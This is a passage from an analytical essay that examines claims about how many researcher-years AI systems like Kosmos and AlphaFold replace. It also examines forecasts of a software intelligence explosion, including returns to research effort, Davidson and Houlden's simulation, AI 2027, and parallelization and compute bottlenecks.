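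They offer two further reasons to believe it. The first is a tally of what Kosmos does. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes a paper and two hours an analysis, a person would need 707 hours, or about 4.1 months of full-time work. The tally measures activity, so it would rise by about two months if Kosmos read another 1,500 irrelevant papers. A specialist in the field would probably read far fewer than 1,500.

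Their other reason is better because it compares Kosmos with work people actually did. In three cases Kosmos reached conclusions that human scientists had already reached after about four months of work each time. But Rodriques and Hinks do not know what share of those months the scientists spent on the finding. Kosmos also started from data that people had collected, cleaned and labelled, and from a question people already thought worth asking. For one of its new findings, about why certain brain cells are vulnerable in old age, the data came from mice up to 28 months old, and the six months do not include the time the mice took to age.

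Quality is also a problem. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. Interpretation is what a scientist would most want from six months of work, and a reader of the report would have to find out which two-fifths of the interpretations were wrong. Edison's later article *Accelerating science at scale* nevertheless simply describes the product as "6 months of research in a single day".

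Rodriques and Hinks think Kosmos shows that METR's measure is too simple, because the length of work a machine can manage varies so much with the kind of work. They mention PaperQA2, an earlier tool that could write well-referenced encyclopaedia articles even though METR's horizon for the underlying model was between 4 and 15 minutes. No single number covers every kind of task, as they say, but their own tally consists of 15-minute readings and two-hour analyses, which METR would count as short tasks done many times. Combining these tasks turns them into a long project, and Kosmos did that part worst.

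Anthropic has a less subjective test, in which it asks a model to speed up code that trains a small language model. In the system cards it publishes with its models, Anthropic treats a fourfold speedup as equal to four to eight hours of a skilled person's work. Anyone can measure the speedup by timing the code before and after, but the equivalent human hours are much less certain beyond fourfold. A sixteenfold speedup would equal 16 to 32 hours if the hours rise in proportion to the speedup, or 8 to 16 hours if each fourfold gain takes the same effort. If the second fourfold gain is much harder than the first, because the obvious changes have already been made, a person might need weeks or never get there. The same speedup is also unlikely on a developer's largest training runs, where engineers have usually made the easy improvements already.

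### A billion years in one

The largest figure is for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who runs its developer, Google DeepMind, told the University of Cambridge that it was "like a billion years of PhD time done in one year". DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins. Working out a single structure by experiment can take years, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. At five years each, 200 million structures would take a billion years.

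The multiplication is correct, and AlphaFold is a great achievement, which Hassabis says two million researchers use. But a billion years of research is what ten million scientists would do in a century. If these years were worth as much as ordinary years of research, AlphaFold would have done more science in one year than humanity had done in its history, and biology would be unrecognisable by now.

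Nobody would have paid for experiments to solve most of the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. Experimenters had solved about 170,000 structures in the fifty years to 2020, according to Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?*. At that average rate, 200 million would have taken them nearly 60,000 years. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, said on the Google DeepMind podcast that a structure costs about $100,000, so the whole set would have cost about $20 trillion. Scientists solved only the structures they thought most useful.

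Jumper also explained why even the useful structures do not speed up medicine in proportion. A new drug costs about a billion dollars to develop, and a $100,000 structure is about 0.01% of that. Blekhman makes the same complaint about Kosmos in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, because reading and analysis seldom hold up a biomedical project.

### Why the years do not add up

Cunningham and Shetty, of METR, illustrate the difficulty with two apple pickers, where the apples stand for improvements to a piece of software or discoveries in a field. A person works slowly but can reach the whole tree, while a robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. After an hour both may have picked the same number of apples, but the robot has used up most of what it can reach, while the person can carry on.

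The model has a simple equation. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The person and the robot put in amounts of effort x_H and x_A, and find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A. Then

apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The robot's effort appears only in the first term, so it cannot contribute to the share 1 − λ at the top, however long it works.

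Multiplying the value of the first run by the number of runs can greatly overstate researcher-year equivalents. Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples, and each run picks nine-tenths of those left within its reach. The first run picks 36% of the tree. If a person picks 36% of the remaining apples each week, that run is worth one human week. The second run picks another 3.6% of the tree, bringing the total to 1.13 human weeks. Further runs would never bring it to 1.15, but multiplying one week by a thousand runs would give about twenty years.

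Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied software by about as much as a week of professional work, but that "you can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." Elsewhere in the paper, they put the figure at around a month, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked together, for an improvement of 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model faster, two patches made with AI help gained about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, gained 21%.

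These results are from early 2026, and newer models can solve harder problems. Progress jumps when a new model brings more problems within reach, then slows until the next model arrives. The mathematician Terence Tao has described AI work on lists of unsolved problems in much the same way. If a developer's machines quickly produce better machines, the slow periods might be barely noticeable.

People who expect a very fast take-off can also reply that the low ceiling applies to today's agents, whereas Chan and colleagues count machines that match human experts at AI research. If such machines can reach every apple, λ is 1, the second term vanishes, and the thousandth week of machine work is worth as much as a human week would be at that point. I find no flaw in that reply, but it means they have to show that the machines can reach every apple.

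How many years of human research a developer's machines could do depends not just on the number of chips, but on whether each machine can do everything an expert can, including coming up with rare deep ideas. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work, as human teams do.

Low prices inflate the totals even when every machine is an expert. A laptop does more arithmetic in a second than a clerk could do in a lifetime, but nobody counts that as a lifetime of accounting, because no one would have hired the clerk to do most of it. The same is starting to happen in research. Kosmos went on sale at $200 a run, and Rodriques and Hinks often run it several times on the same question to see which lines of inquiry it follows. Five runs count as thirty months of research, but a laboratory that had to pay a scientist for thirty months would have thought much harder about whether the question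 was worth asking. The supply of such labour is likely to keep growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked in the title of an article whether there will be work for AI agents, and argued that the computing power now under construction could support more of them than the United States has workers.

Researcher-years can also understate how much research the machines do. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If a superintelligence had ideas that no human team would reach, no number of human years would equal its work, and a total based on tokens would be too low. The total would be too high for the routine parts of the same project, where people would have stopped after the first few useful results.

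## How many years of AI progress could be compressed into one?

Researcher-years measure the labour that goes into research. Several forecasters have tried to estimate how much progress this labour would produce in AI, where machine researchers would be improving their own design. They measure this progress in years at the recent pace, so "three years in one" means that AI would improve as much in one year as it recently did in three.

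AI progress is usually measured by growth in effective compute. If a developer uses twice as many chips and a training method that needs half as much computation, its effective compute rises fourfold. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold. It assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. For comparison, the paper notes that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

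A thousandfold increase in effective compute doesn't make an AI a thousand times better at any given task. Effective compute is a useful measure of progress only if each doubling keeps adding about as much ability as it has in recent years. Davidson and Houlden assume that it will. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh an advance that makes existing abilities cheaper against one that makes new abilities possible.

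Most of these forecasts hold the number of chips fixed, because a developer can use better software almost at once but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The forecasters ask whether there could be a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving only its software. Software accounts for only half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software progress.

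### Whether progress speeds up or fizzles out

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the feedback loop with an imaginary machine researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling is harder. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers need four and a half months. In this example, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

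Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, every later doubling is quicker than the one before. If this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce then grows faster than the difficulty.

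The *returns to research effort*, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The value of r is about 0.6 in the example that fizzles out and about 1.7 in the one that explodes.

An r below 1 still allows a burst of rapid progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

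### The equation and a worked example

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^λ. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

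In ordinary research, labour grows only as fast as companies hire. Once machines do all the research, E depends on A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If E = kA for some constant k, the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1.

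The step from A to E is simple when better software lets each copy run on less compute, but harder to justify when it makes each copy smarter. For that second case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the software improvement, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

They work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software has recently been making training more efficient. Nine doublings then take

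4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Progress reaches the tenfold pace only at the end. By the same figures, the twelve months before that produce a little under three years' worth of software progress. But the example starts at today's speed, whereas a developer that had just added millions of machine researchers would presumably speed up immediately.

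The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, which would stretch the 17 months to about three years if r stayed the same. So two people who agree on r, and therefore on whether progress accelerates, can still disagree about how soon the acceleration would be noticeable.

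If the doublings continued beyond the ninth, software quality in the model would become infinite less than two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the *generation time*, the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential. In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes about sixteen days, while a leading developer's training run can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would need much shorter training runs or ways to improve a model without retraining it from the beginning.

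### How well does anyone know r?

The averages in the worked example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). Ho and Whitfill counted research papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared the growth in papers with improvements in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

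The intervals around those estimates are wide. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fizzle out. Earlier Epoch AI estimates that Eth and Davidson collected vary as widely across kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

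Several things could make the true r lower. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves performance in large training runs but helps relatively little in small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have fewer chances to discover methods that help only at a new scale.

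Other omissions could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat a gain in ability as if it only added researchers, which may understate its effect. Counting papers can also distort the result. For example, a count of language research papers leaves out the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in language models. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research more fully might raise r, because academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

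Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022, instead of by counting papers. This gives a ratio of software progress to research input, r, of about 0.96. That figure counts growth in computing power as part of the input, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. They estimate that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for a third. If only labour grows, and it can partly make up for the lack of extra computing power, they say all their estimates of r should be divided by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

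The case for r above 1 thus depends heavily on how much research can be done without extra computing power for experiments, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. Even good measurements might not settle the matter, because the equation was designed for economies where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs many times within a few years.

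### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden build the uncertainty into the forecast. They start when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Their results depend mainly on three unknowns:

- **The initial speed-up** is the factor by which full automation accelerates software progress. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
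- **The returns to research effort** start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software** lies between 6 and 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that AI progress would speed up by a factor of 8, far less than the 900-fold increase in labour. A simple economic model gave a factor of 15, because thirty times as many researchers would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, and thinking thirty times as fast would multiply that by 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to factors between 10 and 28. They chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

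To get their median r, they start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it to 2.8 because better training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the computing power available for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by the time machines take over the research, which leaves 1.2. The step from 4 to 3 is a cut of a quarter, but Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed computing power is a cut of two-thirds, which would bring the final figure below 1.

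Davidson and Houlden used the Monte Carlo method, running the model many times with a random value for each unknown chosen from its range. Each run doubles the software repeatedly and adds up the time taken. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero when the software reaches its limit. The estimated probability of a result is the share of runs that produce it.

| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
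|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of compressing three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten. They recommend taking at most one significant figure seriously. The estimates change little if AI has to be retrained from scratch in each generation. If AI takes over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of compressing ten years into one rises to 32%, though that version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. None of the versions includes growth in computing power after full automation, which would add to the progress.

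Over a full year, the simulation's results closely follow the guess about the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and the range Davidson and Houlden chose gives a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. Fitting ten years into one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the chance of that is 17%. The results would be almost the same if progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, because the runs that accelerate during the year roughly cancel out the runs that slow down.

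The feedback loop matters much more in a short burst. The initial speed-up alone would give a 21% chance of three years' progress in four months, about half the simulated figure, and no chance of ten years' progress in that time.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its revision

In the AI 2027 *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need on fixed hardware without help from AI. They then estimate how much AI would speed up software research and simulate the calendar time the step would take, letting the speed-up grow during the step.

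| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at the start | Simulated calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 | 0.16 years |

These are medians. The whole journey takes about a year, and by its end the speed-up has reached 2,000.

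Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by supposing that it takes 10 years of research to automate the work of a typical researcher at a leading company, and another 5 to match the best one. Going from 10 years of accumulated research to 15 is about 0.58 of a doubling. They define the next step as twice as large, so it takes 1.17 doublings, which brings the total from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher took another 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million.

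The medians add up to well over a century of human research in about a year, but Davidson and Houlden's forecast uses a different kind of year. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's count, a fixed number of people work on fixed hardware while improvements become steadily harder to find, so each year achieves less than the last. Davidson and Houlden count years at the recent pace of progress, which also include the benefits of a growing workforce and many more chips. By a rough calculation, they give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median. They give the same chance to ten years of progress in one, which suggests that the two forecasts are much closer than the figures of 118 years and three years imply.

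The forecasters have since become more cautious. Their new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), includes growth in computing power and gives more weight to "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once machines write all the code, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress, and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

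In the original forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing computing power helps to offset the slowdown, and the new model still gives a 38% chance of a take-off as fast as the old median. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

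### Precise numbers built on guesses

Critics often complain that these models turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. For example, in one estimate for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied together all the speedups that superhuman AI researchers might bring to software research and got a factor of 417. They thought this was too high and adopted 25, which was close to the results of two other methods based on small surveys and further guesses. Their judgement may well have been right, but the final figure depended on it as well as on the calculation.

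The revised model has a similar problem with dates. It uses METR's time horizons to forecast when AI will fully automate coding, and one setting controls whether successive doublings of the horizon become easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The revision also delayed the forecasters' median date by roughly three to five years, and they say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

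The forecasters admit most of this. In a note added to the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, they wrote that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They argue that people who reject models still have to rely on intuition, and that a model at least lets others see the assumptions and change them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland similarly argued that detailed scenarios are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

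This is a good reason to build the models, and the arguments over r have helped by showing exactly which measurements would change the answer. But the 57% figure comes largely from a guess about the initial speed-up, and this defence gives no good reason to treat it as better established than that guess.

### How this compares with decades in hours

Davidson and Houlden assume that only 6 to 16 years' worth of software gains remain before software reaches its limit. If so, a developer can't get "decades in hours" of AI progress from software alone, however fast the machines become. They say thirty years of progress in one year would take either thirty successive tenfold improvements in efficiency or a major change in how AI works that brings massive progress without much more effective compute. They consider the major change more likely, but their model leaves it out.

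The limit is a rough estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers train the first fully automated researchers with about 10^28 arithmetic operations. They estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24, so AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

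Davidson and Houlden then ask how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People spend only part of their lives studying anything relevant to their work, and much of the teaching is poor. The brain also has to work with slow signals and learn within a human lifespan. These and other factors suggested between four and fourteen more tenfold steps, but they cut the upper figure to ten because fourteen seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice.

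Even six tenfold steps would far exceed the largest measured gain that Davidson and Houlden cite, a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Erdil and Barnett, whose scepticism they mention, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one tenfold step, or about a year's worth of progress by this measure.

Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, six years' worth of progress, would be a millionfold increase in effective compute, starting from AI that already matches top human experts at AI research. A developer could therefore build machines far more capable than people without compressing decades into hours. The AI 2027 forecast comes closer to that rate because it measures progress in years of unaided human research. At its final speed-up of 2,000, thirty such years of work on AI software would take about five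 and a half days. Doing that work in ten hours would require a speed-up of about 26,000.

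## Why might millions of machine researchers not make research millions of times faster?

The simplest objection comes from computer design. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a job that can run side by side. Amdahl's law, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises it, is that the share of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much faster the whole job can go. If nothing can shorten a share s of the job, and the rest goes N times faster, then

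speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

If no amount of machine labour can shorten a fraction s of a research programme's calendar time, the programme can't go more than 1/s times faster. When s is 1%, the limit is 100 times, so thirty years of research would still take about four months even if the other 99% took no time at all. Speeding up that 99% a thousandfold already makes the whole programme 91 times faster, so a further thousandfold adds very little. Thirty years of research could fit into ten hours only if at most ten hours of it, or about 0.004%, were unavoidable waiting.

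Adding workers also can't speed up thinking in which each step depends on the one before. A 100-week project might consist of 60 weeks of work that can be divided among workers, 30 weeks of this sequential thinking, and 10 weeks of waiting for experiments. A million copies working at human speed would still need 40 weeks, because they can't shorten the thinking or the waiting. If each copy also thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the 30 weeks of thinking shrink to about four days and the project takes less than 11 weeks. Thinking even faster could save at most those four days, because the experiments would still take 10 weeks.

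Amdahl's law, however, describes how much sooner a fixed job can be finished. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that more processors also let people take on bigger problems in the same time. A laboratory with millions of machine researchers could likewise run many programmes side by side during the four months of waiting. That would help a lot if the laboratory needed many separate advances, but much less if it needed a long chain of advances, each depending on the one before. The 1% is also only an illustration. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold up AI research.

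The same arithmetic applies to work that machines can't yet do. If people must still do a tenth of a project at their own pace, the project can go at most ten times faster, however many machines do the rest. In Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. But the human share may not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it as shrinking whenever the technology improves, and at full automation only the waiting still limits the speedup.

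### Dividing the work

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Research is different, because two teams that make the same discovery add only one discovery to the world's stock. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

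The growth model behind most forecasts allows for some duplicated work through an exponent, λ, but it sets no limit on how much faster more labour can make research. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, a million times as much research labour makes progress about 4,000 times faster, and a billion times as much makes it about 250,000 times faster.

Trammell asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to raise the output of a robot factory. However many of them join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, since many engineers could then test changes at once. He calls such things *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and put the results together.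 Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is another example. In his model,

useful research effort = the smaller of (raw research inputs, parallelization technology).

If a developer has a million machine researchers but can coordinate only 50,000 of them, the other 950,000 contribute nothing until the coordination improves.

The outcome depends on how quickly it improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of machine researchers, the ceiling never matters, and the usual test of whether r is above 1 still applies. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, an intelligence explosion still happens, but takes longer. In the least explosive case, it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

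Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If he is right, historical data can't show where the ceiling is, because research has seldom hit it. An r above 1 in those data is therefore not enough to show that research would explode on fixed inputs. An r below 1 is still evidence against such an explosion, because an explosion is never easier in his model than in the standard one.

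No developer could have enough chips to try everything at once. A model with ten trillion weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each weight can take only two values, and no conceivable computer could store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. They also have to coordinate. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that the effort a team spends on communication grows roughly with the square of its size. A team of four thousand has about 8 million pairs of members who might need to communicate, and a team of a million has about 500 billion.

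Identical copies should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and knowledge of the project as the others, and it can read their code and experiment logs immediately. It presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he still expects that number to be limited.

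Copies that think alike will tend to miss the same things. Trammell suspects that an Einstein and a Bohr together made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have. He considers this a severe limitation of today's models, which are less varied than a human team of the same size. The limitation may be temporary, since developers can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can retrain a brain.

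A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that accepting half as much total output makes each copy four times faster, which leaves an eighth as many copies. Suppose λ is 0.4, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, while doubling their speed makes it twice as fast. Losing seven-eighths of the copies then slows research by a factor of 2.3, but the fourfold increase in speed makes it about 70% faster overall. On these assumptions, the trade is worthwhile whenever λ is below two-thirds. I think this is the best answer to the problem of coordination, but it doesn't speed up experiments whose duration doesn't depend on how fast the researchers work.

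Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. The researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination software. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows as a problem becomes harder, and the experiment has to separate that effect from the effect of duplicated work.

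In the public contest to train NanoGPT quickly, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It proposes comparing people with agents by finding the budget at which people become better value. This would show how much progress a given budget buys, but Trammell's question is how the result differs when that budget pays for one agent working for a month or for thirty working for a day. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports on about 10,000 agent runs in the same contest. Its agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new methods and needed new human records to keep improving. If that pattern persists, extra copies will run out of useful work quite soon.

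### How long each round takes

Even a perfectly coordinated laboratory has to finish building an improved AI before that AI can help build the next one. Ord's result depends on this generation time, and comparing two feedback loops shows why.

In one loop, every round takes three months, and software becomes 2 times better in the first round, 4 times better in the second, then 8 times, then 16. It is about 1,000 times better after a year and 69 billion times better after two. This growth eventually exceeds any exponential, but the improvement is always finite because only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date. In the other loop, software doubles in each round, but each round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, so infinitely many of them fit into six months. At that point the improvement becomes infinite,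 and the graph has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses.

The rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, their total length grows without limit and improvement never reaches the asymptote. Ord proves that improvement becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The gains don't need to grow, because the same gain in every round would be enough.

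The standard growth equation hides all this by treating improvement as continuous. Whenever its solution grows faster than an exponential, it also becomes infinite on some date. Ord describes a class of growth between the two. One example is

dA/dt = kA log A,

where A could be the number of machine researchers, each contributing slightly more as their numbers grow because they learn a little from one another. A then rises as an exponential of an exponential but is finite on every date. Few continuous equations behave this way. Once there is a minimum time for each round, however, all growth faster than exponential does. A company whose software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore have no proof that it was heading for an asymptote.

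This is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly anyone expected a real infinity. How short the rounds can get matters more in practice. Ord discusses a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which machine researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the acceleration ends just before the four years are up. Speed then grows exponentially, doubling every month, or increasing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord himself warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

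Ord puts the generation time at seconds for redesigning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, months for designing better training, and decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, since each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

Training is probably the most important slow process in AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. Adding chips doesn't shorten a training run proportionally, because each step starts from the result of the last. If every generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, and ten hours would be less than 1% of one run.

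Nobody knows how far developers could avoid this delay by shortening training runs or by improving a model without retraining it. If training became ten times more efficient, a developer could reach the old level of ability in nine days instead of three months, but it would give up the better model that a full-length run would have produced.

### Computing power for experiments

Ideas for better AI need testing, and the tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates this use of computing power from running the machine researchers and training the next model, because a shortage of computing power for any of the three could slow progress. If the number of chips is fixed, a software intelligence explosion depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments.

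Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, two inputs can replace each other fairly well. When it is below 1, each needs the other. If K is computing power for research and L is research labour, the usual formula is

effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The table gives my own illustration, with equal weights and computing power held at 1.

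| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 270 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 250,000 |

With a σ of 0.5, a million times as much labour only doubles research effort. Progress could then explode only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers alone would be enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, so whether progress could explode depends heavily on σ.

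Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of researchers and computing power changed as researchers' wages changed relative to the price of computing power. Using the amount of computation as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

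The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose. As calculations became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if computation could replace expensive staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something as its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

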